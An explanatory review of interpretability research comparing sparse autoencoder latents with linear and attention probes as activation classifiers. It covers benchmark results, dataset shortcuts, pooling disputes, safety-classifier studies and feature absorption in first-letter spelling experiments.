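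Kantamneni and colleagues first suspected that the SAE probe relied on irrelevant latents that happened to predict the English labels. They took the top eight latents for each of three tasks, had one language model describe them, and had another rank the descriptions by relevance. Then they removed the least relevant latents. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question. It did not help on the third task, identifying politicians. The gains were much smaller than the loss from moving to shifted data, so irrelevant latents could not be the main problem.

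The problem was in the most relevant latent itself, which was described as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". Used alone, it had an AUROC of 0.99 on English but 0.64 on the French test. The team had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it did not fire on the French one at all.

Even 0.64 may overstate how well the latent works in French. The latent must have activated on some of the test sentences, since otherwise all the pairs would have tied and it would have scored 0.5. But a latent described as detecting laboratory equipment scored 0.65 on the same French sentences. The team did not investigate why. They suggest that either the descriptions are poor or the test set has some accidental property that such latents detect.

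The latent is narrower than its description because it detects an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. The English training data could not reveal this difference because the phrase and the idea always occur together there. The dictionary may also contain a latent for the French phrase. If that latent does not activate on English text, its difference in average activation is zero, so the selection method can never choose it.

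A linear probe trained on English has no French examples either, but it can use any direction the two languages share. That could explain why linear probes held up better on shifted data. The result shows only that this latent is not a good measure of a general concept of a living room, not that the model lacks one.

### A grammar latent and wrong labels

CoLA, a standard dataset for linguistic acceptability, labels English sentences as grammatical or not. In the SAE with 1 million latents, the team found one latent that appeared to fire on ungrammatical text, but its AUROC on the task was only 0.76. When they read the sentences labeled grammatical on which it fired, many of the labels looked wrong. For example, "He will can go" and "An example of these substances be tobacco" were both labeled grammatical.

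To check, they had three language models judge 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote. It differed from the CoLA label 25% of the time, compared with 13% when the dataset's creators ran a similar check with native speakers. Some of the supposed label errors may therefore be the models' mistakes.

The team then trained three classifiers on the original labels: a linear probe (logistic regression on raw activations), an SAE probe with 128 latents and a classifier that used only the grammar latent. All three had about the same accuracy against the panel's judgements, as did the original labels. On the sentences where the panel and the labels disagreed, the grammar-latent classifier was the most accurate and the linear probe was clearly the least accurate.

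The linear probe had learned to reproduce the mistakes in its labels. A single latent has far less capacity to do that, because training can only adjust its weight and threshold. The team had hoped SAEs would offer this kind of protection from bad data.

But the comparison on disputed sentences favors any classifier that has learned little from the labels. The panel judged every one of those labels wrong, so a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 0% there, while guessing at random would score about 50%. And if the latent has the same overall accuracy as the probe but does better on the disputed quarter, it must do worse on the other three-quarters. For example, if both are right on 75% of all sentences, but the probe is right on 20% of the disputed ones and the latent on 60%, then the probe must be right on about 93% of the rest and the latent on 80%.

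The latent also fires on some grammatical sentences. Among the sentences labelled grammatical, the five that activated it most strongly included "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did," which is unusual but grammatical English. The latent may respond to odd sentence structure more than to errors.

The linear probe could also be used to find wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues listed the sentences labeled grammatical that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical, and most of those labels were wrong. The tobacco sentence was in the top five for both methods. So when a latent and a probe disagree about a CoLA sentence, the probe might have learned a bad label, but the latent doesn't reliably show which one is right.

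### A shortcut that both methods found

Another task is to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT text. One latent had an AUROC of 0.82 on it. Its automatic description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but the team found that it fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The classifiers used only the activation at the last token, which made this difference especially easy to detect.

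The team then applied the linear probe for this task to more than 2.5 million tokens of general text. Like the latent, the probe was most active on punctuation. The two agreed on a property of the dataset that has little to do with who wrote the text. Their agreement doesn't rule out this kind of error because both methods depend on the same labels. One uses them to choose a latent and the other to fit a direction, so both can pick up anything that predicts the labels.

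Punctuation may not fully explain the linear probe's score of 0.975. That is well above the latent's 0.82, so the probe must also use something else, which could be a real difference in style or just finer details of the final token. Removing the endings from all the texts and retraining both classifiers would help distinguish these possibilities.

The best single latents for other tasks show how hard it can be to judge a match from its description:

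| Task | Description of the best latent | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| News story is fake | Conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 |
| Historical figure is male | References to female individuals | 0.892 |
| Place is in Italy | Names of researchers and scientific authors | 0.989 |
| Headline dates from Obama's presidency | Strings of numbers | 0.782 |
| Text is short | Mathematical or programming notation | 1.000 |

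The second latent is useful because its absence indicates a man. The third probably does respond to Italian things, and its description is wrong. The fourth looks like a coincidence of the dataset. The last responds to text length and also scores about 0.99 on three tasks meant to be about news topics. Some of the 113 tasks can therefore be solved without the concept in their name, so a high score on them is not evidence that either method has found that concept.

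Kantamneni and colleagues still see an advantage for SAEs in this kind of work. Researchers already have tools for browsing and describing latents, and they can split an SAE probe into several latents, each of which may reveal a different problem. Studying where a linear probe is most active tends to reveal only the strongest problem.

### Objections and limits

A critic of the study objected to the use of layer 20 for every task. Gemma might represent a concept with a few latents at layer 12 but only as a mixture of many weakly related features at layer 20. A dense probe could combine all of those features, but a probe limited to 16 latents could not. The critic suggested letting each method use several layers. One of the authors agreed that using only layer 20 somewhat favoured linear probes, but expected that changing this would make little difference. The objection has some merit, because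 the team chose the layer where the baselines did best.

The same critic doubted that even a perfect SAE, with one latent for each of the model's features, would do best in this comparison. That resembles Sam Marks's objection to the DeepMind experiment. The author replied that the results matter little to someone who only wants SAEs for discovering unknown features, but still found them disappointing, having hoped that SAEs would be useful more broadly. The results would also be consistent with SAEs accurately capturing the model's own concepts, if those are not the concepts that people want to classify.

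Kantamneni and colleagues call probing a proxy for the usefulness of SAEs, and accept that even the model's true features might improve a classifier only mildly. They suggest running tests on systems whose true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) does this with artificial activations. Linear probes identify the active features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reaches about 0.88. Imperfect SAEs can therefore score below linear probes even when the features are known to exist. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), Choi, Lim and colleagues used another method to recover artificial features almost perfectly in settings where SAEs did badly.

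The authors also accept that a better-designed SAE probe might beat the baselines. A separate dispute concerns combining activations from all tokens instead of using the last one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, concludes that the positive and negative results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in their baselines and in many other ways.

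### Later use of the benchmark

The 113 tasks have become a standard way to compare SAEs with one another. In the original study, the team tested eight SAE designs on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. The designs were published between October 2023 and December 2024, and newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Results from 2026 are similar. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduced a design that applies a learned transformation to the activations, then uses the same vector to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. The design clearly beat existing SAEs on the 36 classification tasks in SAEBench, but only marginally on the 113, where an older design did better in one comparison at layer 20. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 0.765 with one latent and 0.810 with five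 for an SAE trained on rescaled activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Chanin measured 0.763 and 0.800 for a standard Gemma Scope SAE at the same layer.

Small differences like these are hard to interpret. Chanin audited SAEBench, which now includes a version of the 113-task benchmark, and found this benchmark the most reliable of the SAE quality measures. It separated very different SAEs well. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, with three random seeds each. With 16 latents, a different variant scored best for each seed. With one or five latents, the benchmark detected a real but small difference between the variants.

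Other probes can also outperform the linear baseline. Kramár and colleagues trained attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, on 12 of the datasets. These probes had a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for the original study's logistic regression. The comparison did not include SAE probes. The team's own linear probes, trained with settings designed for much larger classifiers, reached only 0.814. The two sets of linear probes differed by 0.13 on the same tasks, which is more than any gap in the table of individual tasks above. An accuracy gap between a linear probe and an SAE probe can therefore depend as much on how carefully researchers trained each classifier as on what information the SAE lost.

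## Cases in which classifiers built on latents did better

Before these negative results, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024) that classifiers built on latents could match or slightly beat classifiers built on raw activations. They compared the two on prompts about biological weapons and asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Latents also did better in several later studies, though much of the argument about those studies is over whether the comparison was fair to the raw probe.

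### Anthropic's study of prompts about biological weapons

The team trained two logistic regressions on synthetic prompts to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, then tested them on other synthetic sets and on one set written by people. One classifier used raw activations from the model's middle layer, and the other used SAE latents from the same layer. The team tuned the penalty on large weights for both classifiers with the same validation set. But the SAE had some extra help, because its training mix included additional biology text, which improved the latent classifier on every test set except the human-written one.

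The results depended on how the team combined the tokens of a prompt. When they took each latent's maximum over all tokens, latents did as well as raw activations on the synthetic prompts, or slightly better. On the human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better than taking the maximum. In a second experiment, with a larger SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations did slightly better on the human-written set. The team was not sure why. Taking the maximum gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt, so the classifier may have overfitted the style of the synthetic data.

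Latents had their clearest advantage on a synthetic set of prompts that the team translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and re-encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The latent classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the classifier built on raw activations. The gap was smaller on the same prompts before translation.

Anthropic's result seems to contradict the 113-task study, where a latent for "living room" did not fire on the French phrase. But a classifier that uses many latents, unlike one that relies on a single latent, can still work when some of them don't fire on translated text. Anthropic's result also comes from a single dataset and an SAE whose training mix was 90% biology.

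### What the SAE left out

The team also trained a classifier on the SAE's error, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $e$ is the error, then $x = \hat{x} + e$, and the score of a linear probe splits in the same way (leaving out the constant):

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e$$

Classifiers built on the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error alone classified the prompts about as well as those built on latents or raw activations. Where latents did worse than raw activations, adding the error to the latents removed the difference.

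Bricken and colleagues suggested that shrinkage might explain this, though they did not test it. Training penalises large latent values, so the SAE tends to rebuild features too weakly. If a feature is present at strength 10 and the SAE rebuilds it at 8, the error contains the remaining 2 units in the same direction. A classifier trained on the error can recover the original signal by multiplying its weights by five. The latents and the error would then hold the same information. Alternatively, the SAE may have no latent for some of the features that distinguish harmful prompts, which would leave those features entirely in the error.

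An individual probe's score can be split very unevenly between the autoencoder's reconstruction and its error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a probe from earlier work that got only 26% of its score from the reconstruction and 74% from the error. No selection of latents can explain most of what such a probe detects.

### A shortcut that the latents exposed

The Anthropic team examined the latents with the most weight in its classifier. One of them counted strongly towards "harmless" and fired on instructions about academic formatting. In three of the synthetic sets it fired on 10% to 15% of prompts, most of them harmless, so it predicted the label there. When the team removed the latent and retrained the classifier, scores fell on most of the synthetic sets but not on the human-written one.

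To see whether the classifiers depended on this shortcut, the team added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, making three variants of each. Both classifiers rated almost all of the 900 variants harmless. The raw classifier had learned the same shortcut, although its weights did not show this in a readable way.

The team looked for a similar weakness in the largest weights of the raw classifier, but the phrases they found fooled the classifiers far less often. The comparison probably understates what a raw probe can reveal, because the team examined single coordinates instead of the probe's whole direction. In the 113-task study, the researchers ran a whole linear probe over general text and found the shortcut based on punctuation.

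### The dispute over pooling

Kantamneni and colleagues suggested two reasons why their results were less favourable to SAEs than Anthropic's. Anthropic had used one task, which might be one of the few where SAE probes win. Its baseline might also have been too weak, because it combined tokens in a way that suits latents better than raw activations.

A latent is zero when it does not fire, so its maximum over a prompt shows whether it fired strongly anywhere. A coordinate of a raw activation, however, mixes many features and can be negative. The maxima of different coordinates may also come from different tokens, so together they form a vector unlike any actual activation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum of raw activations generally worked poorly, although the Google DeepMind team's almost perfect probe for harmful intent used the same kind of maximum.

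They built a stronger baseline with attention pooling, the method that attention probes use. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the score is

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_j e^{x_j \cdot q}}$$

The vector $v$ works like the weights of a linear probe and measures the evidence at each token. The vector $q$ determines the token weights $a_t$, which are positive and add up to 1. Training fits both vectors to the labels. Suppose a prompt has three tokens with evidence of −1, 4 and −1, and the tokens' products with $q$ are 0, 3 and 0. The middle token then gets a weight of about 0.91 and the others about 0.05 each, so the score, which is the weighted sum of the evidence, is about 3.5. Averaging the evidence would give 0.67, and using only the last token would give −1.

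When both used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of tasks. (The earlier figure of 14 tasks in 113 counted how often an SAE probe had the best validation score.) SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks when they could use the maximum over all tokens and the baseline could still use only the last one, but on only 8.7% once the baseline could also use attention pooling. These percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 tasks listed in the detailed results, although Kantamneni and colleagues write that they chose 60 tasks at random.

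The effect of pooling varied widely between tasks, as these AUROC scores show:

| Task | Linear probe, last token | SAE probe, last token | SAE probe, maximum | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet expresses happiness | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| New York location is in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Post is hate speech | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Text is by ChatGPT, not a person | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.979 |
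| Two sentences mean the same | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.867 |

On the first and third tasks, taking the maximum across tokens raised the SAE probe's score by about 0.1. Signs of happiness or hatred can occur anywhere in a post, so a probe that uses only the last token may miss them. On the last task, the maximum lowered the score, presumably because the model can compare two sentences only after processing both.

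The results support the claim that much of the apparent advantage of latents came from access to more tokens. They are less conclusive about whether latents do worse when both classifiers have that access, because the baseline learned how to pool across tokens while the SAE probe had to use a fixed rule. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention pooling might help both kinds of classifier.

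Learned pooling can also do worse than averaging on raw activations. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), an attention probe was the best detector of high-stakes conversations on familiar data, with an AUROC of 0.996 against 0.993 for a linear probe on the average activation. On conversations from another source, the attention probe scored 0.755 and the linear probe 0.774. Probes that used only the last token scored about 0.69.

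### The same question at OpenAI

OpenAI researchers found a similar pattern using activations from a much larger model, GPT-4o. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared classifiers for harassment, violence, wrong answers and film review sentiment. SAE probes that took the maximum over all tokens generally beat linear probes on the last token. Film reviews were an exception when labels were scarce, perhaps because the last token already summarises the sentiment. Taking the maximum of raw activations did not help.

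Tillman and Mossing tuned the penalty on large weights separately for the two kinds of probe. They did not include an attention probe, but they had another way to gather evidence from the whole text. They added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the extended prompt. With plenty of labels, this did about as well as the SAE probe, and with few labels it was usually better, presumably because the model had collected the relevant information at the last token. The method takes more computation, because the model has to process the passage again with the question, so they still recommend SAE probes where the extra computation is too much.

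Their results on shifted data conflict with Anthropic's. In two of four cases, SAE probes generalised worse than last-token linear probes. The weakness appeared when they trained on English and tested on other languages. Unlike Anthropic, they had not given the SAE extra text related to the task. The models, datasets and encodings also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Summed latents for safety classification

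The most favourable academic results come from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. Their tasks included detecting jailbreaks, unsafe instructions and toxic text in several languages. Using public Gemma Scope SAEs for three versions of Gemma 2, they summed each latent's activations over all tokens and replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on these values for all latents, rather than a selected few, usually beat both a linear probe on raw activations and a classifier based on word counts.

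The linear probe used only the last token, while the SAE classifier used all of them. Gallifant and colleagues also tried several SAE sizes and ways of pooling latents, but they did not try pooling for the raw probe. The baseline in the main comparison averaged the best raw-probe scores across all three models, so the SAE classifiers for the larger models were compared partly with probes on the smallest one.

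Their detailed results for toxic text, reported as macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes), show a much smaller advantage. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter base model, the SAE classifier scored 0.794 and the raw probe 0.792. At layer 9, the raw probe was ahead, 0.772 to 0.759. Across three layers of the base and chat-tuned models, each method won three of the six comparisons on text in its original language, and the SAE classifier's largest lead was 0.014. In another experiment, which varied the amount of training data, the SAE classifier scored 0.85 to 0.90 and the raw probe 0.80 to 0.85, so the size of the advantage clearly depends on the set-up.

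Kantamneni and colleagues also tried replacing latent values with ones and zeros, which did not significantly help. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* compares the two studies and argues that pooling alone cannot explain their disagreement, because both examined it. Finding the cause would require a comparison using the same model, data, choice of latents and classifier. But only Kantamneni and colleagues allowed pooling in the raw baseline, so pooling is still likely part of the explanation.

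### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

A case from industry is harder to explain by pooling, because the classifier had to label every token separately. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, deployed the system. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in showing that SAEs are useful.

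To protect customers' privacy, the team trained the classifiers only on synthetic text in English and Japanese, then tested them on real messages. They used activations from Llama-3.1-8B and an SAE with 32,768 latents. On the real messages, the probe on SAE latents found more of the personal data than any probe on raw activations, and its performance fell much less from synthetic to real text.

The team tried logistic regression and two tree-based methods, and kept the best one for each kind of input. This was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, for latents and XGBoost for raw activations. Tree-based methods may put raw activations at a disadvantage, because a tree usually examines one number at a time. Bricken and colleagues had found that latents beat raw activations when both used a decision tree, although the trees did worse than logistic regression. Attention probes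 do not have this disadvantage. Goodfire extensively tuned several versions, which did better than the other raw-activation probes but still worse than the SAE probe on real messages. This makes the study stronger evidence for latents than studies with only a last-token baseline.

Language may account for part of the result. In tests on synthetic data, SAE probes did better on mixed text and on Japanese, which Llama-3.1-8B does not officially support, but raw probes did better on English alone. The comparison between languages is imprecise because the team used different SAEs and, for Japanese, a different version of the model. SAE probes also generally coped better than raw probes with wrong training labels, even in English.

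Goodfire also suggests that its SAE generalised better because it had fewer latents, relative to the size of the activations, than most earlier SAEs. A larger SAE may split a concept among narrower latents, and a small training set may not contain examples of all of them. Gallifant and colleagues likewise found that scores fell as their SAEs grew, but SAE size had little effect in the 113-task study.

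Latents may also be less sensitive to the style of synthetic text. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained spam detectors on a few real examples plus up to 20 times as many written by a language model. SAE probes kept improving even at the highest ratios, while the gains of linear probes tapered off. However, large amounts of synthetic text did not consistently help on a different set of spam messages. Anthropic's latent classifier also did worst relative to raw activations when it was trained on synthetic prompts and tested on human ones.

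The strongest competitor to Goodfire's SAE probe was a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat it when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that probes are still worthwhile because a company can add new ones cheaply without affecting those it already uses, but this is equally true of probes on raw activations.

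## The first letter of a word

Accuracy scores alone cannot show whether a model uses what a probe or a latent detects. Spelling allows a more direct check because the first letter of a word is always known, a language model can name it, and a researcher can alter the activation and see whether the model's answer changes. When Chanin and colleagues ran this check on the word "short", the result supported the probe.

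### The spelling task

Each prompt gives the first letters of a few words, then ends with a word whose first letter the model must supply. For example, one prompt gives T for "tartan" and M for "mirth", then ends with "dog", and the model should answer D. Gemma-2-2B does this well for tokens of any length. The team took the residual stream activation at the final word's token. They trained their letter probes on 80% of the tokens that contain only English letters and tested them on the other 20%.

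They compared each probe with the latent closest to it in direction, using all the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. How the latents fell short depended on L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents had high precision and low recall, so they seldom fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with a high L0, they had low precision and high recall. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but no single L0 was best for every letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

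Some of the low recall comes from feature splitting, in which a concept that has one latent in a small SAE has several narrower ones in a larger or sparser SAE. In one SAE for layer 0, one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase L and another on tokens that start with a capital L. Adding the second latent to a k-sparse probe raises its F1 score by about 0.08. For the letter N, each extra latent adds less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues count any jump above 0.03 as a split. They don't consider splitting a serious problem, because a researcher can easily find both L latents and combine them.

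A concept can also split because it needs more than one direction. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that the usual sparsity penalty then favours extra latents. Suppose a feature varies within a plane, and two latents at right angles cover the plane. An input of strength 1 halfway between them needs both latents active at 0.71, for a total activation of 1.41. A third latent pointing straight at the input needs an activation of only 1, so adding it lowers the penalty even though the first two could already reconstruct everything. The months of the year, which form a ring in Mistral-7B's activations, are one such feature.

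### The word "short"

A latent that seems to cover a whole letter can fail to fire on an ordinary word starting with that letter, and splitting cannot explain this. In an SAE for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on every S word in a sample prompt except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires on that word instead.

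On "short", latent 1085 adds about as much along the "starts with S" probe's direction as latent 6510 normally would. The amount a latent adds along that direction is its activation strength times its cosine similarity with the probe. Latent 1085's similarity is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does when active.

To find out whether the model relies on this, the team set one latent at a time to zero. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation so that nothing else changed. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the right letter:

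$$m = g_S - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq S} g_l$$

Here $g_l$ is the model's raw score (its logit) for answering with letter $l$. Removing latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed $m$ by much less than 0.5. A drop of 6 divides the odds of S against a typical other letter by about 400.

Latent 1085 probably also carries the meaning of "short", so ablating it might have hurt the model for some other reason. To test this, the team removed the component along the probe's direction from the latent's decoder column, using the same projection as amnesic probing, and ablated only what remained. This left the S component in place, and the effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on that component, even though it has a cosine of 0.12 and makes up only about 1.4% of the column's squared length.

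The probe had correctly detected information the model was using, and latent 6510's failure to activate was misleading. If the probe had found only something that tends to accompany words starting with S, leaving its direction intact should not have preserved the model's answer. The SAE still encoded the information, but in a latent where someone looking for "starts with S" would not expect it. Chanin and colleagues call it feature absorption when a general latent fails to activate on some of its cases because a more specific latent also carries the general direction.

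The team also tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and activating the latent for another letter. This often worked with the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9. But the effect varied widely around the average, with some tokens changing completely and others not at all. Absorption could produce this pattern, since setting a latent to zero changes nothing if it is already inactive.

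### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data with four known features. Each feature was a direction in a 50-dimensional space, at right angles to the others. Feature 0 was present in 25% of the inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered every feature perfectly.

The team then made feature 1 occur only with feature 0, just as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Latent 0 still had the right decoder direction, but it now fired only when feature 0 was present without feature 1. Latent 1 fired on feature 1, and its decoder column had become the sum of both features. Features 2 and 3, which were still independent, each still had a clean latent.

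Both arrangements reconstruct the data perfectly, but absorption needs fewer active latents:

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, one per feature | Active latents, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 0 alone | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Features 0 and 1 | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Training can reach absorption gradually. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (none) to 1 (full absorption), and give the two latents these weights:

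| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 0 | $f_0 - \delta f_1$ | $f_0$ |
| Latent 1 | $f_1$ | $f_1 + \delta f_0$ |

When both features are present, latent 0 fires at $1-\delta$ and latent 1 at 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)f_0 + f_1 + \delta f_0$, which equals $f_0 + f_1$ for every $\delta$. The average sum of the latent values is

$$0.05\,(2-\delta) + 0.20 = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

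so each step towards absorption lowers the loss. This proof lets latent 1's decoder column grow longer, which many SAEs forbid. With a column of length 1, latent 1 would have to fire at 1.41 under full absorption, but that is still less than the total of 2 for separate latents.

Absorption can also be partial. When the team let the strength of feature 0 vary, latent 0 usually fired at 1.00 on feature 0 alone but only at 0.22 when feature 1 was also present at the same strength. If the strength of feature 0 dropped to 0.75, latent 0 did not fire. Weaker absorption appeared even when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of its cases. The team also found absorption in SAEs that keep only a fixed number of latents, which have no penalty on latent values, because merging two features frees a place for another latent.

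Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use the word differently in *HiPACE*, where the general latent replaces the specific ones. They study when an SAE does best to represent a family of concepts, such as fruits, by a single shared direction. If $k$ members of the family are present at once and $\alpha$ is the size of what distinguishes each member, the shared direction gives a lower loss when the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ is at least $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. A token is only one word, so for spelling $k$ is 1, and latents for single words always give the lower loss.

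### Measuring absorption

To count cases like "short", Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter, allowing for splits. They then collected the tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents were active. For each of these tokens, they estimated the effect on $m$ of ablating each active latent. They counted a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

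The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. It is probably an underestimate, since it excludes cases in which the main latent fires weakly or several latents absorb the feature together. It also can't be measured after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

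Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure for SAEBench that worked at every layer, so they dropped the ablation. They measure how much each active latent adds along the probe's direction $p$, scaled to length 1. Let $M$ be the total from the main latents and $A$ the total from other latents whose contribution is positive. A token counts as a case of absorption if

1. the probe classifies it correctly,
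2. $M$ is less than $x \cdot p$, the amount of the probe's direction in the activation itself, and
3. $A$ is at least a set fraction of $x \cdot p$.

The token's score is then $A/(A+M)$. If the activation contains 10 units of the S direction, and the main latents supply 3 while the others supply 6, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. Tokens that fail the second or third condition score 0. The result for an SAE is the average over all tokens the probe gets right. Karvonen and colleagues set the required fraction to 0 by default and let any number of latents count, so many small, accidental overlaps with the probe can add to the score.

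They describe the probes as ground truths for the model's feature directions, so the absorption score cannot also be evidence that the probes are right. The score measures everything along the probe's direction and treats any shortfall as a fault in the main latents, so an SAE could receive a high score even if the probe had found a direction that the model doesn't use. The word's spelling confirms that the probe gave the right answer, but not that the model uses the same information. The ablation tests that separately, because it measures the model's answer, which was not used to train the probe or the SAE.

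Absorption can be counted without a probe. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the geometric account of concept matching, counted a token as absorbed if a latent specific to some of the letter's tokens fired and no main latent did. Across SAEs that keep the $k$ largest values, these counts correlated at 0.975 with a probe-based measure, and at 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without the probe. The amount of absorption is therefore not an artefact of the probe, although this measure still uses the letter labels and does not test what the model uses.

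### Low recall without absorption

The Washington team examined 36 SAEBench SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens. In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, but no other latent had absorbed the tokens they missed. These SAEs had no latent for the whole letter. Across the SAEs, the share of tokens that the main latents missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. A probe and a latent can therefore disagree often even where absorption is rare.

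Absorption was most common in wide, sparse SAEs that keep the $k$ largest values. With about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40, such SAEs absorbed 22% to 32% of the tokens that the probe got right. Raising L0 almost eliminated absorption but caused a different problem:

| Result for SAEs with 65,000 latents | L0 of 40 | L0 of 160 | L0 of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which only a specific latent fires | 35% | 4% | 0% |
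| Chance that a main latent fires when a specific one does | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Precision of the first main latent | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| F1 score of the first main latent | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Letters on which that latent fires for at least half the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 640, the latent chosen for one letter fires on at least half the tokens that begin with each of about nine letters. It misses no tokens that begin with its own letter, but it is useless for detecting a particular letter.

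The team also looked at why the main latents did not fire. In the sparsest SAEs of this type, which keep only the 20 largest latent values, the main latent's encoder gave a positive value on 85% to 96% of the tokens where only a specific latent fired, compared with 2% to 12% for a random latent. The encoder had usually detected the letter, but the SAE set the value to zero because it was not among the 20 largest. In ReLU SAEs, the value was zero or negative by definition, but it still ranked in the top 3% of all latents.

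Real latents also match letters less closely than those in the four-feature example. For each SAE and letter, the team took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these latents closely matched their letter. Most were too broad and seemed to detect the letter somewhere near the start of the token. The latent for B, for example, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Absorbing latents can be just as imprecise. In one SAE, a latent for the fragment "st" absorbed 306 of the 682 S tokens that the main latent missed, but it also fired on "estanding". This supports Chanin's suggestion that the model may not treat a first letter as one simple feature.

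The probe can also be wrong on tokens where the latent doesn't fire. When a latent was too broad but still missed a few of its letter's tokens, the probe typically classified 36% of the missed tokens correctly, compared with 97% of those on which the latent fired. Many of the missed tokens were non-English words, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber". The team concludes that the model itself encodes the first letter of these words weakly. Both methods can therefore fail on such tokens without a flaw in either.

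### SAEs designed to reduce absorption

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. They contain several nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. A small dictionary has no room for a latent for "short", so if a general latent in it didn't fire on "short", the reconstruction would have an error. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), this design cut first-letter absorption on Gemma-2-2B from 0.49 to 0.05 at the same sparsity, but explained two percentage points less of the variance in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven designs they tested. As the dictionary grew, absorption worsened only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs but clearly in the other designs.

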